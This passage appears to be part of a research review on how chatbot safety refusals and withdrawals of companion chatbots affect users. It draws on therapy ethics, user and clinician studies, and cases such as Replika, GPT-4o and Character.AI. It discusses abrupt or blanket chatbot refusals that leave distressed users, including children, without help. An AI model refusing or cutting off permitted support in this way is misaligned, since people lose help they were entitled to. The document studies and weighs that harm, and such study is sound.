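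A chatbot that gives a crisis line number and then stops responding would meet about half of this standard, since it suggests another provider but does nothing to prepare the person for the change. But the codes would not always support continuing. Under the American Counseling Association's draft *ACA Code of Ethics*, counsellors who lack the competence to help must suggest suitable referrals, and if the client declines these, they "discontinue the relationship". A general-purpose chatbot arguably lacks that competence with a suicidal user. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested instead offered to keep talking after the user had declined the referral.

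The codes record what a profession has agreed is decent and prudent, but they aren't evidence about outcomes, and nobody has shown how much harm a referral or a month's notice prevents. They also define "harm" too narrowly for a count. A draft revision of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) describes the duty to avoid harm as weighing benefits, risks and consequences, which is close to the idea of net harm. But it defines harm as maltreatment and excludes "perceived negative outcomes" of professional decisions. That definition may suit a document about professional fault, but a count of a safeguard's effects should include a person's distress whether or not anyone did something wrong.

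### From attachment to avoidance

Ni and Yang have carried the idea of abandonment over to chatbots. Their December 2025 paper gives the name "abrupt refusal secondary harm" to the psychological harm that follows when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. The theory has four steps:

1. **Attachment.** A person in distress confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and comes to feel safe with it. Ni and Yang take this step from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. Later researchers extended it to adult relationships, including therapy.
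2. **Rupture.** The safety rule fires and a script replaces the warm replies. Therapists use "rupture" for a breakdown of trust or cooperation with a patient. The user has come to see intentions and care in the chatbot, and so experiences the change as a rejection. Having no understandable reason for it makes it worse.
3. **Distress.** The user feels confused, ashamed, abandoned or helpless. Ni and Yang expect this to be stronger in people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression.
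4. **Avoidance.** The user trusts the chatbot less, and may also become less willing to seek help from people.

The theory covers only the harm that the manner of the refusal adds to the distress the person brought to the conversation. In the sum for net harm, this harm is the delivery part of c. The theory leaves out the other part of c, the loss of whatever good the conversation was doing.

It is a hypothesis, and the direct evidence for it is anecdotal, consisting of the anonymous RedNote post and some remarks from users who disliked being refused. Ni and Yang describe the steps as a heuristic for future research and make no definite causal claims. They also disclose that Ni founded a company working on human–AI interaction in education and mental health.

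The last step matters most for safety and has the least evidence behind it. Someone who has a wretched evening and then calls a friend has suffered a real but limited harm, while someone who concludes that asking for help leads to rejection may be in more danger for months. Nobody followed up with the RedNote user to find out whether they began to avoid asking for help. A chatbot's refusal may instead push some people to call someone they had been putting off calling.

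The theory makes predictions that researchers could test. The same refusal should hurt a user who has confided in the chatbot for months more than one who has just started using it. A refusal that comes with an explanation should hurt less than one without. And people who get an abrupt refusal should be slower to seek help afterwards than similar people who get a gentle one. Interviews with users offer some evidence on the first two predictions, but testing the third requires following users outside the chat.

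### How far the analogy goes

Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist. The chatbot and the user have not agreed on goals, the user has not given informed consent to treatment, and there is no professional accountability. There is also no treatment plan, so they never reach a point where the work is done. Therapy ends best when both sides agree that it is time, and chatbot use has no real counterpart to that kind of ending.

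A refusal is also usually a smaller loss than the end of therapy, because the user can often open a new conversation a minute later and the same chatbot will answer. It is more like a therapist declining to discuss one subject than one who ends treatment. Forced termination is a better comparison for a company that removes a companion or shuts down its service.

The user may be worse off than the patient in another respect. A patient who loses a therapist has at least found a way into care once. Ni and Yang are most concerned about people whose only outlet is a chatbot, because they can't afford therapy or are afraid of what others would think. A referral may not get them any help. A therapist would normally know whether a patient had anyone else to talk to and could plan the ending around that, while a chatbot may have no information beyond what the user has typed.

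People can become attached to a product whose maker never promised them care, and losing it can hurt them. The lack of a promise is a reasonable argument against blaming the company for abandonment, and perhaps against holding it legally responsible, but it has less force in a count of harms.

In practice, the duty of care means that a therapist who is ending treatment has to think about what the patient will do next. Many stay open to further contact, as 78% did in one of the studies that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed. In another, two-thirds of patients got back in touch within three years, mainly about issues related to the ending. Therapists therefore sometimes find out that an ending went badly, but a chatbot company that doesn't arrange to hear from people afterwards mostly won't.

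### A staged exit and its risks

Ni and Yang propose the Compassionate Completion Standard as an alternative to the abrupt refusal. It borrows from several kinds of therapy, including methods for repairing ruptures, and has three parts.

The first comes before any crisis, when a user starts looking for emotional support. The chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and that it will tell the user if one of them applies. This corresponds to informed consent in therapy.

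The second part begins when a rule fires. The system flags the risk internally but continues the conversation. It slows the pace, acknowledges what the person is feeling and explains in plain language that a rule limits what it can discuss. Then it offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, help with a message to someone the person trusts, or a plan for calling a helpline.

In the third part, the chatbot takes responsibility for the limit by saying something like "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." It helps the person work out what to say when they reach out, checks that the plan suits them, and tells them how the conversation can resume later.

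Much of this resembles what the ethics codes ask of therapists, and some of it looks easy to try, since explaining a rule in advance takes a few sentences. Other parts are more doubtful. Ni and Yang want the law to give users a right to know that a chatbot's empathy is simulated, yet one of their sample lines has the chatbot talk about what is "safe for both of us", as if it too were at risk. The invitation to come back could also strengthen the attachment that, on their own theory, made the refusal painful. It would suit a company that earns more when people return. Therapy has the same problem with the patients who found it hard to leave.

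Ni and Yang themselves raise the most serious worry about a staged exit. It takes longer than a hard stop, so it may prolong a dangerous conversation, a problem they call "safety risk drift". Hard stops exist largely to prevent this. The chatbot could say something harmful in each further reply, and the person spends time with it that they might have spent talking to a crisis counsellor.

In the invented example from the arithmetic of net harm, halving c, the risk that the safeguard adds for people it rightly flags, raised the net number of serious harms prevented from about 0.35 to about 3.7, assuming the safeguard still removed 30% of those people's original risk. If drift in the longer conversation cut that 30% to 17.5%, the gain would disappear, and below 17.5% the gentle exit would do worse than the abrupt one.

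Ni and Yang call for randomised trials of their standard that also check whether the extra steps lengthen high-risk conversations. The trials would need to record what people did in the following days as well as how the exit felt, because people might prefer the gentler version even if fewer of them then called for help.

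## What users and clinicians report about refusals

The simplest way to find out whether a safeguard has hurt people is to ask them. Health services in England and Wales have surveyed psychotherapy patients this way, and the answers depended heavily on what was asked. Research on chatbot refusals is at an earlier stage and consists mostly of interviews and small surveys. These can reveal unexpected kinds of harm but can't show how common those harms are or what caused them.

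### Asking patients whether therapy hurt them

In 2012, the National Audit of Psychological Therapies began sending questionnaires to 76,950 people in England and Wales who were in therapy for anxiety or depression, or had recently finished it. About a fifth replied. In earlier interviews, patients had distinguished upsetting moments during therapy from harm that persisted, so the questionnaire asked whether people had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment". About 5% said they had, and almost 8% were unsure. People who did not think they had received enough information before therapy were more likely to report lasting bad effects (8%, against 5% of the rest).

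*Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions* (McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues, 2021) reports a later English survey with the same question. It covered specialist services, whose patients tend to have more severe or complex problems. Of the 662 respondents, 14.1% reported lasting bad effects, but only 14.8% of the people who got the survey returned it. Among those who did not think they had received the right number of sessions, 44.8% either reported lasting bad effects or gave a neutral answer, compared with 17% of the others. Stopping too soon may have hurt some of them, but people who had a bad experience may also look back more critically on everything the service did.

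A single question can't show what the harm was. The Negative Effects Questionnaire instead lists 32 things that may happen during treatment. According to *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, its developers drew on patients' own descriptions, advice from other researchers and a review of the literature. For each item, patients say whether it happened, how badly it affected them on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether the treatment or other circumstances caused it. *Internet-Administered Emotional Awareness and Expression Therapy for Somatic Symptom Disorder* quotes several items, including:

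- "I think I developed a dependency on my therapist"
- "I experienced more unpleasant feelings"
- "I felt that the quality of the treatment was poor"

*Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* added a third possible cause, so that patients could attribute side effects to the therapy under study, another therapy or other circumstances. A questionnaire about a chatbot would similarly need to distinguish the refusal from the rest of the conversation and from whatever had upset the person beforehand.

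Detailed lists of negative effects tend to produce much higher figures. In the random national sample described in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, 83.2% of patients reported at least one negative effect, and 56.6% blamed the therapy for at least one. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which some therapies cause deliberately. Figures also vary with the patients surveyed. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* cites a study in which 37.3% of inpatients but only 15.2% of outpatients reported a side effect on the same questionnaire. A company reporting that "5% of users" had been harmed would therefore need to state what it asked and which users it surveyed.

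In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, 55 of 74 participants had come across negative effects in their work, but only eight had heard about them in basic training. Participants named discontinuing treatment as one cause of these effects.

*Anna vs. Judith* (2026), a randomised comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, included a 20-item version of the Negative Effects Questionnaire. The questionnaire covered a whole course of therapy rather than a refusal, and there is still no consensus on how to interpret its scores.

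### Five phases of a refusal

Like the designers of the therapy surveys, Tang and colleagues asked the people involved. In February 2026, they reported surveying 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewing six of the users and ten of the professionals. They concluded that a refusal has five phases, beginning before the conversation and continuing after it, and that harm can arise in any of them.

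| Phase | What one user described | What some interviewees wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | News stories and friends had led him to think of ChatGPT as a friend | An early explanation of limits and risks, like the label on a medicine |
| Trigger | She was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't break curses for her | A question about what the person means before any refusal |
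| Wording | She felt shame at the suggestion that she had brought up something inappropriate | Wording that puts the limit down to the system and not the user |
| Referral | Advice to take a walk ignored what life is like for disabled people | Local services, and a choice between them |
| Aftermath | She moved from ChatGPT to Gemini | A later check on whether the person had contacted anyone |

In the interviews, users distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, in which the chatbot steers towards another subject while seeming to carry on. One woman said that soft refusals may feel kinder to newcomers, but she had come to prefer hard ones because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered a rule. The stock phrases in soft refusals also spoiled the voice she relied on for support. A developer that replaced every hard refusal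 with a soft one might therefore upset some of its most regular users.

Ni and Yang's theory of abrupt refusal predicts that refusals hurt attached users more, and that an explanation softens them. The interviews weakly support both predictions. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend took its refusals very hard. But another man, who saw the chatbot as a tool, felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him during an online conflict, so people may not need a strong attachment to feel rejected. As for explanations, the woman who preferred hard refusals liked how Replika, a companion app, apologised that it was still learning to talk about a topic.

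That woman is also the one who described the shame and the advice to take a walk, and who expected to be "more alone and more sad" without ChatGPT. Her account is detailed and thoughtful, but with only six users interviewed, one articulate person can shape much of what readers believe about refusals.

Refusals sometimes helped. The man who had felt he was losing a friend said that when ChatGPT shuts him down, he realises he is getting too worked up and starts to feel better. He also lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The woman who preferred hard refusals is wary of the 988 crisis line because it once checked her location and she worries about calls that end with police at the door. In the net harm sum, the same referral may remove a good deal of risk for him and almost none for her.

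People can react similarly when a human intervenes. One professional said that clients often get upset when a clinician has to act on their suicidal intent, and that some decide to reveal nothing more. A therapist can try to rebuild trust at the next session, but the interviewee doubted that a chatbot could. If professionals' interventions also make some people less open, part of the harm may come from overriding what a person wants, however well a developer words the message.

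### Ratings near the neutral midpoint

The survey ratings were less negative than the interviews. Tang and colleagues used a seven-point scale on which 4 was neutral and lower ratings meant more harm. On average, users rated the refusals in the scenarios at 3.64 and professionals rated them at 4.07. The averages already mentioned for short-term and long-term effects were 3.49 and 4.07, respectively.

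All four averages are within about half a point of neutral (4), even though the scenarios came largely from complaints. The researchers searched Reddit and the news for accounts of refusals and got 2,791 results, of which only 18 were relevant. Most of the 18 were negative, and the researchers condensed the full set into seven scenarios. If refusals were plainly harmful, mostly bad experiences would probably score well below neutral. People rarely post about a refusal that did them good, so a fair sample of refusals might well have scored higher.

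Many participants must have judged a refusal clearly harmful or clearly helpful, even though the average was near the neutral rating of 4. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their average, was 1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals. It would have been about 2 if half the participants had chosen 2 and the other half 6. The scale also treats a step towards harm as the same size as a step towards help, which may be wrong if the harm is a serious injury and the help is some useful advice.

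The 0.43-point difference between users and professionals is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance could easily produce a gap that size with groups this small and ratings this spread out. The two groups also rated different mixtures of scenarios, since users got ones that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals got theirs at random. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal when seeking support, so the rest had to imagine how it would feel.

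The higher long-term ratings fit the accounts of people who resented a refusal and later came to accept it. One user accepted that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help him. Nobody followed up with the participants weeks later to see which feeling had lasted.

### Refusals to children

Practitioners who work with vulnerable young people were more critical of refusals. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 such practitioners in the United States, including social workers, educators, psychologists and therapists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from children, with two real chatbot replies to each. They then said which reply was better and whether the child would end up better or worse off.

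The researchers chose pairs that differed in some interesting way, such as length or whether the reply suggested talking to a trusted adult. Only three of the 12 scenarios paired a refusal with an answer. In one, a child wanted to leave home secretly with a little brother. In another, a 12-year-old with little food at home asked how to take some from a shop. The third involved a couple aged 14 and 16 who wanted a baby.

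One practitioner called refusal "a missed opportunity". Each of these children has revealed a serious problem, perhaps for the first time, and a bare refusal gives them no follow-up questions and no suggestion of who else could help. Another practitioner described children who have heard all their lives that they can't rely on anyone. If such a child finally asks for help and gets none, that confirms their belief, and they may stop asking. This prediction deserves some weight because the practitioner has worked with such children, but the study did not follow any children to test it.

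Practitioners also found serious harm in replies that engaged with the child's message. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for ideas for a boyfriend's 33rd birthday, and one chatbot suggested presents without mentioning the boyfriend's age. Another chatbot advised a hungry child to talk to a parent, although the parent's addiction may have been why there was no food. In a scenario with possible signs of suicidal thinking, a practitioner worried about a reply that only supplied the information the child had asked for. Practitioners therefore objected to leaving a child with nothing else, not to withholding dangerous information. Most wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the problem and guide the child towards a trusted adult or a suitable service.

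They disagreed about much of the detail:

- **Whom the child should tell.** When a chatbot suggested that a child speak to their mother, one practitioner endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous.
- **What to withhold.** Some worried about risky information, while one found it hard to object to an answer that the child could find through a search engine.
- **How much to disclose.** One did not want chatbots to mention that school staff have to report abuse. It is true, but it might frighten a child out of speaking up.
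- **Whether to help at all.** One thought that none of these conversations should take place in ChatGPT. Others preferred imperfect support to none.

These disagreements make it hard to score a reply as safe or unsafe from its text alone. The same message could come from a child whose mother is dependable or from one whose mother is the danger. Cha and colleagues suggest that chatbots should ask for more context before giving advice, though some practitioners worried about how much children would then reveal about themselves.

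Cha and colleagues conclude that refusal can cause harm, and they criticise safety benchmarks that reward it. The interviews support the first claim only with a small amount of expert opinion. If the scenarios came up equally often, only about 10 to 14 of the judgments concerned a refusal, and they do not report how many of those went against it. The messages were also invented and only one turn long. A real child could have replied, and the chatbot might then have offered more.

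### People in crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. Tang and colleagues ran a separate study that happens to have the same numbers of survey respondents and interviewees.

Of the 53 people, 42 were satisfied with their conversation with the chatbot, and about 60% went on to do something known to help in a crisis, such as using a coping technique or contacting a friend or a professional. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep without calling.

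Much of the case for a hotline script depends on referrals leading to some calls. The sample of 53 people studied by Ajmani and colleagues is too small to show that they never do, though the paper comes close to that conclusion when it says such referrals "do not bridge users to helpline use". Even if all 53 had received a referral and 5% of people in their position call, a group of that size would contain no callers about one time in 15. If a crisis rule acted on a million people a week, a 5% call rate would mean 50,000 calls.

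The way the researchers recruited and questioned people may also have skewed the accounts. They recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation, and asked for each person's most memorable experience of turning to AI in a crisis. Someone who had followed a referral and got help from a counsellor might mainly remember the counsellor, not the chatbot. People who had tried a chatbot once and given up on it had less reason to take part. Only four of the 53 participants said they turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal thoughts, so the accounts provide little evidence about the people for whom crisis rules matter most.

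High satisfaction doesn't show that the chatbots caused the good outcomes, since some people would have phoned a friend or calmed down anyway. The answer a person wants also isn't always good for them. An advocate who runs a support group for obsessive compulsive disorder explained that people with the condition may seek reassurance compulsively, and that each reassuring answer can reinforce the compulsion. A chatbot that gently declined to answer and encouraged them to tolerate the uncertainty might do them more good.

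The three studies are less independent than they appear. Microsoft employs some of the researchers on each, and the Ajmani study also shares authors with the paper by Kaveladze and colleagues. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be, though the participants' accounts are no less genuine.

### Teenagers' accounts of restrictions

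Teenagers describe different harms from age restrictions, which can take away the whole service. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Most of the posts were about companion chatbots. One user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another argued that many teenagers use these apps for comfort and creativity, not mainly for sexual content. Some wanted protection, including sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing everything at once.

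Age checks caused a further harm. One user left a platform that asked to verify their face because they feared being hacked or identified. Such a check can drive away people the restriction would have allowed to stay, including adults, and a count of blocked minors would not include them.

The same collection also includes posts about harms that a restriction might prevent. One user told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued the roleplay with sexual language and unwanted touching. Another used a chatbot almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A reader needs both these posts and the complaints about restrictions to see why the restrictions exist and what other teenagers lost because of them.

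Nobody verified the writers' ages, and Namvarpour and colleagues make no claim about how common these experiences are. A teenager who lost access and soon took up something else would have little reason to post about it in a forum for chatbot users.

### From accounts to counts

The audit in England and Wales used interviews with patients to word a question, then a large survey to get a percentage. A chatbot company could similarly survey a random sample of users whose conversations a crisis rule had interrupted, asking them all the same questions a week later. The existing accounts suggest asking about shame, worries about privacy and delays in seeking help. The survey should also ask about good effects, such as calling someone sooner than planned, because it can't measure net harm if it asks only about harms.

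Even a large survey would measure feelings better than effects. People can usually say whether a refusal made them feel ashamed, but it is much harder for them to say whether they would have called a friend that night if the chatbot had kept talking, because they only experienced the refusal. Patients make the same kind of guess when they fill in the Negative Effects Questionnaire and attribute a negative effect to "the treatment" or "other circumstances".

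Some of the people who matter most will not answer the survey. A user who called the crisis line, got help and stopped thinking about the chatbot may ignore it, which makes the refusal look worse than it was. Someone so hurt by the refusal that they deleted the app may also ignore it, which makes the refusal look better. Users who have since died can't reply. The replies alone can't show whether the survey misses more users who were helped or more who were hurt.

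## What happened when companion chatbots were changed or withdrawn

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone on a known date, researchers can compare what users wrote in public before and after the change. These posts offer evidence of how users felt beforehand, which a survey sent after a refusal can't provide. Companies have made such changes several times to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. These changes took away much more than a refusal does. They also left more evidence, though nearly all of it comes from social media.

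Four cases differ a good deal in why the company acted and how much warning it gave.

| Event | Reason | Notice and taper | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role play, February 2023 | An Italian order about risks to minors | None | Tone of Reddit posts before and after |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o in August 2025 and retires it in February 2026 | A newer model, with less emotional reliance among its stated gains | Almost none in August, about two weeks in February | Tone and content of posts on Reddit and X |
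| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Safety of minors | About four weeks, with a shrinking daily limit | Comments from some users |
| Doubao and Qwen close companion features, July 2026 | New national rules | Rules public for about three months | No published data on users |

### Replika's missing feature

Replika is a companion app from the American company Luka. In early 2023, paying users could engage in sexual role play with their companions, and roughly half of all users were in what they considered a romantic relationship with theirs. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka on 3 February to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face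 a large fine.

Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play in every country, without telling users first. A companion that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why or how long the change would last, and some wrote that they were in crisis. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

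The order concerned minors and applied only in Italy, so adults in other countries lost the feature because of how Luka chose to respond. Any assessment of the removal depends on the alternative used for comparison. Compared with doing nothing, the removal may have protected some children while upsetting many adults. But if Luka could have told minors and adults apart, it could have blocked only minors and avoided most of the adults' distress.

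### Reading a forum before and after

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the main study of such changes, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each company's update with the 30 days after it. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum, where the update replaced GPT-4o. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had turned into someone else.

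Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages don't measure how many users became ill, because they cover only posts about loss and no clinician assessed anyone.

The before-and-after comparison assumes that if Luka had changed nothing, about 13% of posts would still have been negative in February. This is fairly believable because the rise was so sudden. Loneliness or a lack of offline friends may explain why these people reacted so strongly, as De Freitas suggested to Boles, but neither changes across a whole forum in one week.

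De Freitas and colleagues tested two other explanations for the rise in negative posts in the 2024 version of the Replika study, which covers 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. They first looked at the same weeks in 2022, in case posts always became more negative in February. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points that the season can't explain. They then looked at a June 2023 update that added a feature called Ask Replika. The share of negative posts fell by four points after that update, so users weren't simply complaining about updates in general.

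These checks make it very likely that the removal upset forum users. They are less useful for estimating how many people it hurt, because the people posting were not the same before and after. The forums averaged about 93 posts a day before 3 February and about 374 a day afterwards. Even positive posts rose, from 24 a day to 60. Many of the later posts must have come from people who had seldom posted before, or from regulars who were now posting far more. Because posting changed so much, the comparison can't give a figure for net harm. Following individual accounts would solve part of this problem, but it would still miss users who never post.

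The measured size of the effect also depends on the method. The daily averages in the 2024 version imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the removal and 38% after it. The 2026 paper has the same final figure but starts from 13%, which makes the rise about twice as large. The posts were presumably selected or sorted differently for the two versions.

It is even harder to tell how long the distress lasted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, reports that negative posts stayed more common for close to a month.

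That is a minimum, because the posts in the 2024 version end on 28 February, 25 days after the order. The 2026 paper's data end in early March. Neither covers 24 March, when the old version of the chatbot came back, so neither can show whether restoring it undid the harm. These data also can't distinguish someone who felt fine by April from someone who was still grieving in the summer.

A negative post is also a crude sign of harm, since an angry demand for a refund counts as much as a post expressing despair. De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a scale of 0 to 100, users rated how much they would mourn at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected to be no more disappointed by losing their Replika than by losing a favourite app or car. Mourning therefore seems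 to be the better measure, at least among people keen enough to answer a survey on Replika's official channels. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* also describes a survey of actual users soon after the removal. Those who felt that their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health, although people in worse mental health may also have been quicker to feel that way.

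The forum data also don't include any of the harms that the change prevented. For example, a 14-year-old who would otherwise have come across sexual content on Replika in February 2023 had no reason to post about not seeing it.

### GPT-4o goes twice

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but many people used it as a companion. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, OpenAI restored it as an option. In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

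Only part of this was a safeguard. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but it also presented GPT-5 as a better model in general, and companies routinely replace old models. Some of the distress should therefore be counted as a harm of a safety measure and some as a harm of a product upgrade, but nobody can say in what proportion. The switching in September, by contrast, was clearly a safeguard. It affected people at emotional moments and gave no warning at the time. But users protested about it under the same hashtag as everything else, so its effects are hard to isolate.

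According to Boles, OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 ahead of time, but this did not amount to warning people that they were about to lose GPT-4o. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. This may have seemed a harmless joke to people who thought of GPT-4o as software, but for those who thought of it as a friend, it was a small delivery harm that OpenAI could easily have avoided.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user mourned "Hugh", an "emotional support cryptid", and wished they had been able to say goodbye. About 13% described the model as a tool their work depended on, and 6% expressed both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

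Given this breakdown, some of the increase in negative posts in the ChatGPT forum will have been about grief, and some about disrupted workflows or weaker writing, which are real losses of a different kind. The 30-day window also continues well past the restoration, so it mixes days without GPT-4o with weeks in which some users had it back.

Lai also found more protest in posts that mentioned losing the choice of model. Of these, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. So did 16 of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief and betrayal showed no clear difference. This is a correlation within a small set of posts from only 381 accounts, but it suggests that the amount of protest is a poor guide to the amount of grief. A company that brought back the choice of model might reduce the protest without doing much about the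 grief.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) read 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, but the analysis didn't adjust for other ways the two groups of posters may have differed. Still, a company that monitored only English-language complaints could badly misjudge the reaction elsewhere.

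The second withdrawal came with more notice, but people still protested. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts between August 2025 and March 2026, in which users cited the relationship they had built up, the shortcomings of the replacement and the unfairness of the decision. AJC's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?* (2026) reports that more than 23,000 people signed a petition against the retirement. ChatGPT had at least 700 million weekly users by then, so about three in every 100,000 signed. That is still far more people than most clinical trials enrol, and a harm that is rare among ChatGPT's users can still affect thousands of people.

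Comparing August with February would not isolate the effect of notice. By February, people had known for six months that OpenAI might take the model away, and those who could easily move on had probably done so. OpenAI had also worked some of GPT-4o's "warmth" into newer models, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, although some users said these models did not talk the same way.

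Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother in Semafor's article, considered herself married to a ChatGPT companion named Lucian. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight. A professional oversaw her taper and the target suited her life, which a single retirement date for all users can't offer. Her 15 hours a day also show that keeping the model available can do harm.

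### Character.AI's four weeks

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and it had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day at first and then gradually less, which makes this the only one of the four cases with a real taper. The company said its preparations also included new ways for teenagers to make videos and stories with the characters.

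Some people who favoured protection thought the withdrawal was still too fast. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for a public health notice. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, called for slower weaning, even though it advises against companion chatbots for anyone under 18. A person can consistently think that teenagers should never have had these companions and that taking them away quickly is dangerous.

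A year later, nobody has published data on how the teenagers fared. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Those comments show that the ban distressed some people, but not how long the distress lasted or whether the shrinking limit softened it.

Slower weaning prolongs whatever harm the ban is meant to stop, so it isn't automatically safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100,000 teenagers, open-ended chat causes one serious harm a week and ending it over four weeks causes ten in total. Adding eight more weeks at half the usual amount of chat would cause about four further harms, so the longer taper would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four of the ten. If the four-week ending caused only three harms, a taper of that length would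 add more harms than it could prevent. Both sides of the argument over Character.AI were in effect guessing at the real figures.

### Endings that people choose

The same MIT Media Lab study looked at endings of all kinds, including ones that users chose. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions and had 307,717 after removing deleted and empty posts. In a random sample of 500, 10% were about a companion that had ended or substantially changed.

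That would come to about 31,000 posts. The paper also reports that a preliminary analysis found more than 80,000, which is much closer to 10% of the original collection than to 10% of the readable posts. Either way, endings are a common topic in these forums. But nearly two-thirds of the collection had no readable text, and the users who deleted their posts may have included some of the most upset.

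The researchers then read posts closely to see how people made sense of their loss. Users who grieved intensely also tended to see the companion very much as a person. Users who thought the change might be reversible could get stuck trying to fix the companion. This complicates the case for restoring a product after an outcry, as Luka and OpenAI did. Restoration ends the loss for people who get their companion back, but if users learn that protest can reverse a withdrawal, some may find it harder to accept the next one.

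People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. This may be because, as in psychotherapy, people who choose to leave are often ready to. Leaving by choice can still be painful. One married father had spent more and more time in a fantasy world with a chatbot that played a knight who protected him. He uninstalled the app for the sake of his family, and wrote that he felt empty and broken.

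No major platform had deliberately designed how a companion should end, according to the study. Without good company-designed endings to compare with the bad ones, the study can't show how much of the grief a better ending would prevent.

### Did China's rules require closure?

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's best-known chatbots, closed their companion features when national rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, although the rules didn't ban such features for adults.

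The law firm City-Yuwa translated China's rules into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 1 lists their purposes, including the sound development of these services, national security and people's lawful rights. Article 2 applies the rules to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists what providers must do, including safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users, which suggests that the services may keep operating.

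According to CGTN (2026), the outright ban covers only virtual relatives and romantic partners for users under 18, and companies need a guardian's consent before offering other human-like interaction to children under 14. The policy encourages companionship services for elderly people.

A company that couldn't reliably tell adults from minors may have had to close its virtual partners to comply. Others may have decided that a companion feature in a general-purpose app wasn't worth the assessments and the legal risk, since the rules hold providers liable for breaches (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Either way, much as with Replika, a regulator acted mainly to protect minors, and companies took something away from adults too.

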